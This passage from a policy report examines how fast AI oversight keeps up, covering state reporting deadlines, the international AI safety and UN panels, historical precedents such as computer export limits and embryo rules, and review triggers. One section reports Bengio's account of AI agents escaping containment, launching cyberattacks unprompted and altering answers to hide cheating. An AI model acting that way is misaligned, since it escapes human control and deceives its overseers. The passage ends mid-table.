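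ARI's plan would let the regulator adjust the compute threshold without a new law and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. That would remove the slowest step in the California example. However, ARI says only that the reviews should follow "a fixed cycle", without saying how long, and it leaves open whether the regulator would be the Department of Commerce or several agencies. These are large gaps for a plan with a four-day reporting deadline. A review every four years would leave the threshold about as outdated as the EU's could become.

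Proposals to override state law create a different risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a frontier developer's blueprint for writing the three state laws into a federal one and then preempting the states. It appeared alongside the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill with an expiry date. If Congress copied the 10²⁶ threshold without appointing anyone to update it, a mistake in the number would apply nationwide, and states might no longer be free to correct it.

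### Have developers met the deadlines so far?

There is very little public evidence either way. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026, and the Accord's first deadline had not yet arrived. Outsiders can check compliance with the duties that require publication, and the leading developers do publish frameworks and system cards.

SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the three-monthly summaries from the state's public records law, so journalists can't request them to check whether they arrived on time. The exemption is reasonable because the documents may reveal security weaknesses, but it leaves most of the evidence of compliance in the state's hands.

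The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the Office of Emergency Services' first incident report as due on 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology's first review of the definitions is due by the same day. Both could easily be late or lack substance, given federal agencies' poor record in the survey by McCray and colleagues.

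Even an incident report that arrives on time will leave gaps, because the law requires anonymised, aggregate information about incidents but not the number of late reports or missing summaries. Including those two figures would reveal no trade secrets and would let legislators see whether the deadlines work.

### Can agencies read what they receive?

A common objection to shorter deadlines is that reports can arrive faster than officials can read them. In an invented example, ten large developers each send an office one report a quarter, or 40 a year, and the office has enough staff to examine exactly 40. If the office switches to monthly reports to get findings about a month sooner on average, it receives 120 a year. After one year it has 80 unread reports, which is two years of work, so if staff read the reports in order, the newest one waits two years.

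The objection has some force against the state laws as written. All three require officials to review developers' incident reports, but none expressly requires anyone to review the quarterly summaries. Officials could therefore leave a summary unread without breaking the law, even if it arrived on time and showed a serious problem.

The workload is still modest because few companies qualify as large developers. New York and Illinois charge those developers for the cost of running the law, so the budget can grow with the work. California's SB 53 has no such fee. The workload would rise sharply if legislators widened the definition of an incident to include cases like the Hugging Face break-in, so they would have reason to settle the funding at the same time.

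ARI accepts that the objection applies to its own plan, under which examiners would test models and inspect developers continuously. It expects that the government could maintain the necessary expertise but probably couldn't carry out enough examinations. It therefore proposes letting accredited private firms take over some checks once enough of them exist, while federal examiners keep a share of the work in every area. ARI concedes that a market of such firms may never emerge.

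Agencies can also save time by asking for less in each report. If four of five developers have nothing new to disclose, each could send one page confirming it, and staff could spend their time examining the fifth. Developers may misjudge what counts as new, so the agency would still need to check some of the one-page reports.

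## How often should international scientific panels report?

State agencies hear from individual developers, but governments can get an overall picture of AI's capabilities and dangers from two international scientific panels. Neither panel can change rules, and each publishes a full report about once a year.

### A yearly report that needed updates

Governments asked for the first of these, the International AI Safety Report, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. It began as follows:

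| Date | Publication |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report |
| January 2025 | First full edition |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and their risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on risk management and technical safeguards |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition |

Both full editions came out shortly before a summit. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, notes that the first preceded the summit in France, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) links the second to the summit in India. The timing makes sense because ministers pay most attention to AI around a summit, but it doesn't depend on how fast the findings go out of date.

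The Key Updates were a response to that problem. In the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain that AI advances "too quickly for a single yearly publication" and that much can change within months, sometimes within weeks.

Their own figures support this. In October 2025 they put the 50% time horizon of the best models at over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Before the next full edition came out in February, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR now puts at five hours and twenty minutes. Part of that increase comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks.

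The same update put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in over 100 subjects, at about 26% in August 2025. Models released in early 2024 had scored under 5%. By mid-2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was reporting a top score of 45%.

Out-of-date scores are easy to correct, but the second full edition contains an out-of-date reassurance, which is more serious. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own and altered their answers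 to hide their cheating.

These incidents are technically consistent with the February statement, because an agent can escape a test environment and still be recoverable. But a minister who had read only the February edition would have been badly prepared for them. That edition also covers only evidence published before December 2025. If the next one appears in February 2027, readers will by then be relying on evidence at least 14 months old. At the 131-day rate, the time horizon would grow more than ninefold in that time.

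### The UN panel

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The panel must produce one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend any. It may add thematic briefs as needed, and its co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Military AI is outside its remit, so it has no part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

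Negotiation and recruitment took up most of the time between the decision to create the United Nations panel and its first report. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024 and settled its terms in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days, it would have grown about 30-fold between the decision and the report.

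The panel writes that traditional policymaking "has not been able to keep pace" with AI. It notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while the web took about 15 years to reach a billion. Its only reference for the claim about policymaking is a research project on what AI will look like in ten years. The panel did not measure how long governments take to respond, so the claim is the shared judgement of 40 experts.

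The panel has more support for its account of the causes. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the technical staff to assess frontier models. Policymakers can choose from more than 40 types of governance instrument, but those who use them rarely measure whether they work. The panel also restates the evidence dilemma, but its source is the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, also co-chairs the panel. The agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

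The UN describes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as an early-warning system, but an annual report can't really serve that purpose. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page schedules the next report for May 2027, in time for a meeting of governments in New York. Any earlier warning would have to come through the panel's thematic briefs or its updates to the General Assembly, and the panel doesn't have to issue either by a particular date.

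### The climate panel's slow cycle

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for a body of this kind, works far more slowly. Its assessment cycles usually last five to seven years, but the sixth took nearly eight, from 2015 to 2023. For the first volume of that assessment, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and dealt with some 78,000 review comments. Government delegates then went through the summary line by line until all accepted the wording.

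Climate science reports can be years apart because the field's central findings change slowly. A 1979 American study estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the IPCC gave the same likely range in 2013, so nobody who relied on a six-year-old figure was badly misled. By contrast, AI test scores from six years ago are useless for policy today.

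Between assessments, the IPCC publishes special reports on narrower questions, much as Bengio's team does with Key Updates. Governments requested the special report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and received it in October 2018. If an AI panel took the same 34 months over a special report, the time horizon would double almost eight times before the panel finished.

The delay comes mainly from years of drafting and several rounds of review. The final session, for line-by-line approval, lasts a week or two. An AI panel could therefore seek government approval without taking nearly as long as the IPCC. Governments would then find it harder to dispute the findings later, because they would have accepted each sentence.

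The drawback is that any government can soften or delay a sentence. Governments can also block the timetable, and at several meetings in 2024 and 2025 they failed to agree on when the seventh assessment reports should appear.

Both AI panels have avoided this. The International AI Safety Report gives its writers full discretion over its content, and the experts whom governments nominate only give feedback. The UN panel publishes whatever has the "broad consensus" of its members, none of whom has to endorse every point, and the UN does not review the result. This lets the panels publish quickly, but no government has committed to anything they write.

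### The ozone treaty's fast procedure

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires assessments at least every four years. On that measure it is four times slower than the AI panels. Its advantage is a procedure, called adjustment, for turning an assessment into a binding rule:

1. Expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of the alternatives report to the treaty's member countries.
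2. A country that wants tighter limits proposes an adjustment, such as an earlier phase-out date. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposal to all members at least six months before their next meeting, which normally takes place every year.
3. The members try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
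4. The UN notifies every member of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

An adjustment can change the amounts and dates for chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a new group of chemicals normally requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Members used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustments, which tightened the limits on chemicals already in the treaty, took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals, took effect about 25 months after the meeting, in August 1992.

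The following table shows the average number of months from a finding to a binding rule, combining those two delays with different reporting intervals. The figures assume that a new finding waits half an interval for the next report and that governments decide on the day the report comes out.

| Reports | By adjustment | By amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Every 4 years | 32 | 49 |
| Every year | 14 | 31 |
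| Every 3 months | 9.5 | 26.5 |

Reporting every year instead of every four years saves 18 months, slightly more than the 17 months saved by using adjustments. The AI panels already report yearly, so switching to quarterly reports would save four and a half months, about a quarter of what a fast procedure would save. At present neither column applies to them, because no government has to act when they publish, and reporting more often would not shorten the rest of the lag.

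The link to binding decisions can also shorten the interval. The Montreal Protocol requires assessments at least every four years, but the first three scientific assessments came out in 1989, 1991 and 1994. In late 1991 scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over northern mid-latitudes in spring and summer as well as in winter. In November 1992 the protocol's members moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The new date became binding in September 1993, within two years of the report.

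The procedure was only one reason for the success in reducing CFCs. A handful of companies made most of the world's supply and were developing substitutes, and anyone could measure progress in tonnes. Governments might have moved much more slowly if the chemicals had been harder to replace.

### Could AI have something similar?

Some of the conditions for a treaty are in place. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China about 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90% of it. A treaty could require testing above a compute threshold and let its members adjust the threshold after each scientific assessment. Adding new kinds of duty would still require an amendment. Similarly, the European Commission can add uses to the AI Act's high-risk list but can't ban a practice by itself.

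This procedure is much less promising politically. A country that accepts it agrees in advance to obey decisions it may have voted against. The Inquirer reports that when the UN appointed its panel, which can't bind anyone, a US representative objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies". A government that objects to an advisory panel is unlikely to accept binding majority votes soon.

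A country could still create a weaker link between international reports and national rules in its own law. Under Britain's climate legislation, an independent committee reports on progress every year and the government must publish its response by 15 October. A similar AI law might give ministers 90 days to state publicly which national rules they would change in light of an international report, and why they would leave the others unchanged. Ministers could still decide to change nothing.

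### What faster reports would cost

Quicker reports might get less review. About 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and dozens of individuals reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In the first Key Update, Bengio and colleagues thank five people by name for feedback, although government nominees and senior advisers also took part. Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of the two formats, so it is unclear how much the extra reviewers improve accuracy.

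The Key Update also had a much narrower scope. Narrowing the scope is a safer way to save time than cutting review, and Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the full edition by dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The UN panel, by contrast, covers subjects ranging from agriculture to child safety. Many of these change slowly enough for a yearly report. For example, the panel's finding that AI serves only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages will probably still be true in 2027.

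Appointing a broad membership takes less time than one might expect. The UN took nearly six months to find and appoint the 40 members of its panel, but it has to do this only once every three years. Broad membership also brings in people whom governments might not send. Bengio and colleagues list China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers, while the UN panel has two American and two Chinese members.

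The two bodies could make the present system more useful by coordinating their publication dates. In 2026 their full reports came out five months apart. If the International AI Safety Report stays in February and the UN panel moves to May, governments will get two reports within three months and then wait nine months for the next.

Panels could also update figures separately from judgements. A few staff can update a table of test scores within days of a new result. Deciding whether current systems could escape human control requires a broad panel, but the panel needn't rewrite a whole report to do so. Each full edition could end with a list of perhaps ten main judgements, which the panel would confirm, change or withdraw every three months. Under this schedule, the panel would have had to revisit its February statement on loss of control by May, and again by August.

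## How did earlier oversight bodies keep up or fall behind?

The ozone treaty is one of the better examples of governments acting on new science. The six cases below, from computing, air pollution, weapons and biology, are more mixed. Some overseers reviewed their technology too rarely, while others reviewed it often enough but then took years to act.

### Export limits on fast computers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. It set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This limit is the closest precedent for today's compute thresholds.

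*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records most of the changes to the limit. *Export Controls* (GAO, 1999), a report by Congress's auditors, lists the speeds of the chips then on sale. The table shows the limit for military buyers in about 50 countries that the government considered risky. From August 2000, a single limit applied to all buyers in those countries.

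| Limit (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | When machines reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 | September 1993 | September 1993 | By 1999 the most common laptops were faster |
| 1,500 | 1994 | 1994 | A single Pentium III chip, October 1999 |
| 2,000 | October 1995 | January 1996 | Single chips from AMD and Motorola, October 1999 |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 | A four-chip server due in July 2000 came close; many new desktops by 2004 |
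| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 | An eight-chip server due in July 2000 came close; the fastest ordinary desktops in 2004 nearly did |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | August 2000 | A server with four Itanium chips |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | Early 2001 | Far above ordinary desktops in 2004 |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | One of ten expected manufacturers by May 2002 |

The first figure comes from HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993), which reports that the previous limit was only 12.5 MTOPS. The comparison with Itanium servers comes from IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits*.

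The limit of 2,000 MTOPS lasted nearly four years before ordinary chips passed it, and officials expected this. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), a laptop above the limit would be on sale by that autumn. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that the old rules would also have covered. Podesta expected commercial chips to rise from about 1,200 MTOPS to between 2,500 and 5,000 within a year.

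The government announced the new limit of 6,500 on 1 July 1999, before these products arrived. But in 1997 Congress had imposed a six-month wait between the President's written justification and a higher limit, so the change took effect only in January 2000. In the meantime Apple launched the Power Mac G4, whose slowest version ran at about 2,500 MTOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* slightly overstates the restriction by calling it a ban on sales in 50 countries, because civilian buyers there could get a machine if no department objected within ten days of being notified.

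In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) asked Congress to cut the wait to one month, which would have brought in the new limit before the autumn. He also ordered a review every six months. RFE/RL reports that reviews had previously been due every two years. By the formula for average lag, the shorter review cycle shortens the average lag by nine months, and cutting the wait to one month would have shortened it by five.

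Each new limit took six months to take effect, so it was out of date by the time it applied. On 1 February 2000 the administration confirmed that it would enforce the 6,500 limit and announced the next one on the same day. CCRE, the industry's lobby group, predicted in *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export* that new chips would soon make the latest limits obsolete. Congress shortened the wait that October, and *50 U.S.C. Chapter 56*, as amended, sets it at 60 days.

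The wait was meant to let Congress check the President's reasons, which were often thin. In 1999 GAO found that the President's report did not assess how foreign military use of the computers newly freed from controls would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found the same fault in the justification for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. That justification also named ten companies whose machines would soon reach the new limit, but only one was making such a machine. Officials had accepted the industry's claims without checking them. The Commerce Department rejected GAO's criticism, and the State Department argued that buyers could link smaller computers together anyway.

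By then the limit, which had once lagged behind the market, was ahead of it. It had risen almost a thousandfold since 1993, doubling about every ten months. Most new desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, less than a tenth of what the government allowed.

Officials changed the threshold seven times in those years but kept measuring it in MTOPS. In 1995, a study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense had concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. One weakness was that it did not account for the computing power buyers could get by linking permitted machines. The United States and its partners in export control did not agree on a replacement until December 2005.

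A computer's speed was also a poor measure of the danger it posed. John Hamre, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, pointed out at the 1999 briefing that engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine. He opposed tying the limit automatically to the speed of new computers and asked for people to reassess it every six months instead. A formula could have kept the limit up to date, but the limit would still have depended on a poor measure of danger.

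### Five-year reviews of air quality

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards at least every five years. The agency has to keep up with medical evidence, which accumulates over years as researchers follow people exposed to pollution. Five years is a reasonable interval for that, but the EPA has seldom met the deadline.

The EPA set a standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, in 1979 and completed reviews in 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020. The gaps were about 14, 4, 11, 7½ and 5 years, and even the last review missed the five-year deadline by a couple of months. The agency's record on lead is worse, because it took 30 years to tighten the 1978 standard.

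The most quoted figure for delay comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence, Climate Change Regulations*. It counts 196 of 200 regulations since 1993 as late, by an average of 2,072 days, or more than five and a half years. The institute is a persistent critic of the EPA, and its count pools the air quality standards with two other programmes, so the average is a weak guide to delays in the five-year reviews. Congress's auditors reached a similar but milder conclusion. GAO (2005) found that the agency had done almost everything the 1990 amendments to the Act required, but much of it late.

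In each review, staff assess the new science, outside advisers criticise the assessment, and the agency then proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The results can impose heavy costs on industry. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) describes the process as politicised, because the standards affect whether companies can build or expand plants.

A known review date can become a reason to delay action. In September 2011 President Obama stopped the EPA from tightening the ozone standard ahead of schedule, partly because the next review was due in 2013 and he did not want states to start work on a standard that would soon change again. The EPA then missed the 2013 date.

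Unusually, this law lets private groups sue over a missed deadline. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court asked to order deadline for action on overdue smog standards* describes how several groups sued over ozone, citing an EPA estimate that stricter limits could save up to 12,000 lives a year. A federal judge gave the agency until 1 October 2015, and it finished that day, two and a half years late. Missed deadlines for other pollutants have also led to lawsuits. The Daily Journal's *EPA missed deadline to revise air quality standards, lawsuit alleges* (2023) reports one over nitrogen oxides, filed a few months after the review was due.

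Yeatman (2014) objects that lawsuits over missed deadlines let whoever sues set the agency's priorities. Congress has given the EPA more duties with deadlines than it has money to perform, and nearly all the plaintiffs are national environmental organisations. When a court orders one review, staff have to set aside other work. This is a fair objection to the number of deadlines but a weaker one to the lawsuits, since a court can make the agency finish a review but normally leaves the result to the agency.

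Still, this programme is one of the five that passed the screening in McCray and colleagues' survey, so its reviews do happen, though late. The review clauses in the AI Act and California's SB 53 contain no similar right to sue, although general administrative law may offer some remedy.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Unlike the EPA, a temporary body may no longer exist when a review is due. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as a temporary body in August 2018. It closed on 1 October 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

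The commission reported frequently. It published an initial report in July 2019, an interim one that November and three sets of recommendations during 2020, before its 756-page *Final Report* in March 2021. It deliberately timed its reports around the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and staff drafted many of the recommendations as text that legislators could put straight into the bill.

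Much of the advice on computing hardware held up. The commission wanted the United States to subsidise chip factories and stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip-making. It also urged Washington to work with Japan and the Netherlands to keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of China. Congress approved about $53 billion for the chip industry in July 2022. The Commerce Department restricted exports of chips and equipment that October, 19 months after the *Final Report*, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. The commission also recommended that only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons and that Washington seek the same commitment from its rivals. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed the principle together in November 2024.

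The commission's proposal for a shared national computing facility for AI researchers moved more slowly, taking nearly four years to reach a pilot even though hardly anyone opposed it. The commission recommended a task force and pilot in early 2020. Congress set up the task force in January 2021, the task force delivered its plan two years later, and the pilot opened in January 2024.

Other parts went out of date quickly. The commission wanted the government to double its non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Microsoft alone spent more than $40 billion on capital projects, mainly for computing, in its 2024 financial year, so the target no longer seemed as bold as it had in 2021. The commission's advice on testing dealt mostly with systems that agencies build or buy. It included little on what a company should do before releasing a general-purpose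 model to the public, which became a central question of AI policy within two years.

At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown about eightfold between the *Final Report* and the release of ChatGPT. If the commission had still been open, it could have issued a short supplement in early 2023. Instead, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which took on many of the former staff. It could publish whatever it liked, but it had no mandate from Congress.

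Some of the commission's advice became outdated because AI changed after the commission finished its work, not because the commission was slow. That advice assumed people would develop and use AI in a particular way. The advice that lasted concerned things that take years to build, such as chip factories, or principles that don't depend on what models can do.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

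The commission also opposed a global ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, partly because nobody could verify compliance. By then, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing such weapons for seven years, and they still are.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, from the UN's disarmament office, begins with the members' decision in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. ("LAWS" are lethal autonomous weapons systems.) A formal group of government experts replaced those meetings after 2016. The members have renewed or rewritten the task several times:

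| Decision | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions that such weapons raise |
| 2015 | "Discuss further" |
| 2016 | "Explore and agree on possible recommendations" |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 |

The timeline lists only 62 days of formal meetings from 2017 to 2023, or fewer than nine a year. More time might not have helped. The group met for 20 days in 2021, its most in any of those years, but adopted no substantive report. Its main product came in 2019, when the members endorsed 11 guiding principles after three years of work.

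The obstacle is the consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision and applies even to drafts. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, records provisional agreement on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, but no part is final until the whole text is agreed. A country can therefore accept a paragraph for years and still reject it at the end.

The review conference of November 2026 was supposed to start negotiations based on the draft. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., the proposed text still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument that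 included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but Farge also describes diplomats arguing for hours over a few words.

Nations at the UN talks on autonomous weapons gave themselves two more years and did not decide whether the result will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026. If the nations meet the new deadline, they will have agreed on a text 15 years after first deciding to hold talks, and countries would still have to ratify it if it is binding. Activists report that armed drones able to strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

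Calling all of this delay is a little misleading, because Russia and the United States wanted to stay free to build these weapons and did not need more time to understand the question. The procedure let them do that, which is a problem a review clause can't fix.

Countries that want binding rules could negotiate them outside the convention, as governments did for landmines. After talks under the convention failed to produce a landmine ban in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they signed it 14 months later. Most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably involve the same trade-off, producing rules faster but binding the countries least likely to build the weapons.

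### The Warnock Committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Britain had no law on IVF or on research with human embryos, and no timetable for writing one. The government appointed a committee in July 1982, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, and it reported two years later. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990. The authority created by the Act began licensing clinics and laboratories in August 1991, 13 years after Brown's birth.

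The committee's best-known recommendation was that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At around that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three members opposed any research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock wanted a limit that most people could live with and that inspectors could check by counting days, and she did not claim that biology settled the moral question.

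The slow pace helped the rule in one respect, because a quick decision in 1985 might well have stopped embryo research. In February of that year the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have done so, but opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Over the next five years scientists campaigned for research and began to show what it could do. In April 1990 a London team reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. A few days later the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research.

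In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985. It inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit. The authority had no legal power, but most of the people who could break the rule depended on the council's grants or the profession's approval. In practice, then, the lag was closer to seven years than to 13.

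Warnock's 14-day limit lasted because the technology took so long to reach it. In 1984 scientists could keep an embryo alive for little more than a week. Two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, got to 12 or 13 days in 2016, 32 years later, and stopped their experiments because of the limit. A similar AI rule would be a capability threshold that no developer approached until the 2050s. Since 2016 scientists have pressed for more time, and in 2024 the British authority proposed a limit of 28 days.

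Other parts of the Act became outdated sooner. It defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but cloning, which produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, doesn't involve fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned human embryos therefore fell outside the law, much as general-purpose models had fallen outside the first draft of the AI Act. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks. In 2003 Britain's highest court decided that the 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos, because Parliament had aimed to regulate all embryos created outside the body.

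The Act also let ministers add new research purposes by regulation, which they did in 2001 to allow work on stem cells. The 14-day limit was therefore harder to change than the details around it. This division makes sense when drafters can tell which parts the technology will affect first. Warnock's committee judged this well for the limit and badly for the definition of an embryo, though it could hardly have foreseen the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

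An American panel suggested a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock did. The government let the panel lapse in 1980 and no law followed, so the early proposal made no difference.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The United States moved much faster on genetic engineering. In 1973 biologists in California spliced genes from one organism into bacteria that could copy them. In July 1974 a group of leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. That October the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). NIH issued its first safety guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the researchers' appeal.

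These strict guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment and sorted the rest by risk into four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms. Riskier work also required bacteria weakened so that they couldn't survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their NIH funding. Companies without NIH funding didn't have to follow the guidelines, but most did.

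The first revision took 30 months and had to go through hearings, an environmental assessment and a review by the department above NIH. The new version, issued in December 1978, made later changes much easier. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed it in public, and the director of NIH then decided. No legislator had to vote, and the RAC met several times a year.

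After that, NIH issued eight more versions by May 1986, about one every eleven months. By the early 1980s most routine experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. The rules were loosened in response to evidence as well as lobbying. Researchers had run experiments to test the feared dangers. In one, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them into mice to see whether the animals became infected. The results were largely reassuring, and no illness traceable to the new techniques appeared.

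The RAC's record is less impressive where it couldn't act alone. In 1983 it approved the outdoor release of a bacterium engineered to protect plants from frost. Opponents sued, a judge found that NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and the test didn't go ahead until 1987. Few of the affected scientists opposed the early revisions, almost all of which loosened the rules, so the RAC's speed is weaker evidence that such a committee could tighten rules as fast.

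Reporting eventually failed as well. The RAC had extended its reviews to gene therapy in the 1980s, and researchers had to report serious harm to patients immediately, but nobody was checking whether they did. In September 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then asked researchers across the country for their records of trials using the same kind of virus, and received 691 reports of serious adverse events. Researchers had submitted only 39 of them on time.

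NIH reduced the committee's role as experience with gene therapy grew. In 1997 it ended the RAC's power to approve individual trials, leaving that to the Food and Drug Administration, and in 2019 it stopped the committee's remaining case-by-case reviews. The committee continued under a new name to look at emerging technologies in general.

### Slow review or slow decision?

In the table below, "review" means finding out that a rule is needed or no longer fits, and "decision" means all the steps from that finding until a rule is in force.

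| Case | Review | Decision | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer export limits | Every two years, then every six months | Six-month wait for a new limit, later 60 days; ten years for a new measure | Decision |
| Air quality standards | Due every five years; took 4 to 14 for ozone | Comes at the end of each review | Review |
| National Security Commission on AI | Several reports in three years, then none | 19 months for chip export controls; nearly four years for the computing pilot | Review after 2021; decision on some advice |
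| Autonomous weapons | Meetings most years, but few days | No binding rule after 13 years | Decision |
| Warnock Committee | Six years from the first birth to the report | Six more to the Act | Both about equally |
| Recombinant DNA committee | Several meetings a year | 23 months for the first guidelines; then a new version about every 11 months | Little delay after 1978 |

A shorter review cycle would have helped most with air quality, provided the EPA had the staff to complete the reviews. It would have done almost nothing for the talks on autonomous weapons. For computers, more frequent reviews helped officials only until the six-month wait became the main source of delay.

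These six cases can't show how common such delays are. They are famous or well documented, often because something went wrong, and all but two are American. Rules that kept up with their technology lead to fewer lawsuits, audits and newspaper stories. The survey by McCray and colleagues started from a broader list of programmes, but estimating the typical delay would require a random sample of rules, including those nobody complained about.

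## Should reviews follow the calendar or be triggered by events?

A scheduled review starts even if nobody has noticed a problem, which matters most when changes are slow or hidden. But its date doesn't depend on how the technology changes. If a model's abilities jump the day after a half-yearly review, the overseer may not look again for six months. A triggered review could start within days, but only if the drafters picked the right trigger and somebody is watching for it.

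### Four kinds of trigger

AI laws and company policies use four kinds of trigger:

- A compute trigger fires when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation.
- A capability trigger fires when tests or expert judgement put a model at a defined level of ability.
- An incident trigger fires after an accident, an attack or a near miss.
- A request trigger fires when a person or body named in the rule asks for a review.

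| Trigger | Delay | False alarms | Missed events | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | None, since developers plan their computation before training | Large models well behind the frontier | Efficient smaller models, and models improved after training | Train just below the line, or leave some computation out of the count |
| Capability | Weeks of testing, or longer if nobody has a suitable test | A noisy score crosses the line by chance | The tests are too easy or cover the wrong skill | Test weakly, or interpret the level generously |
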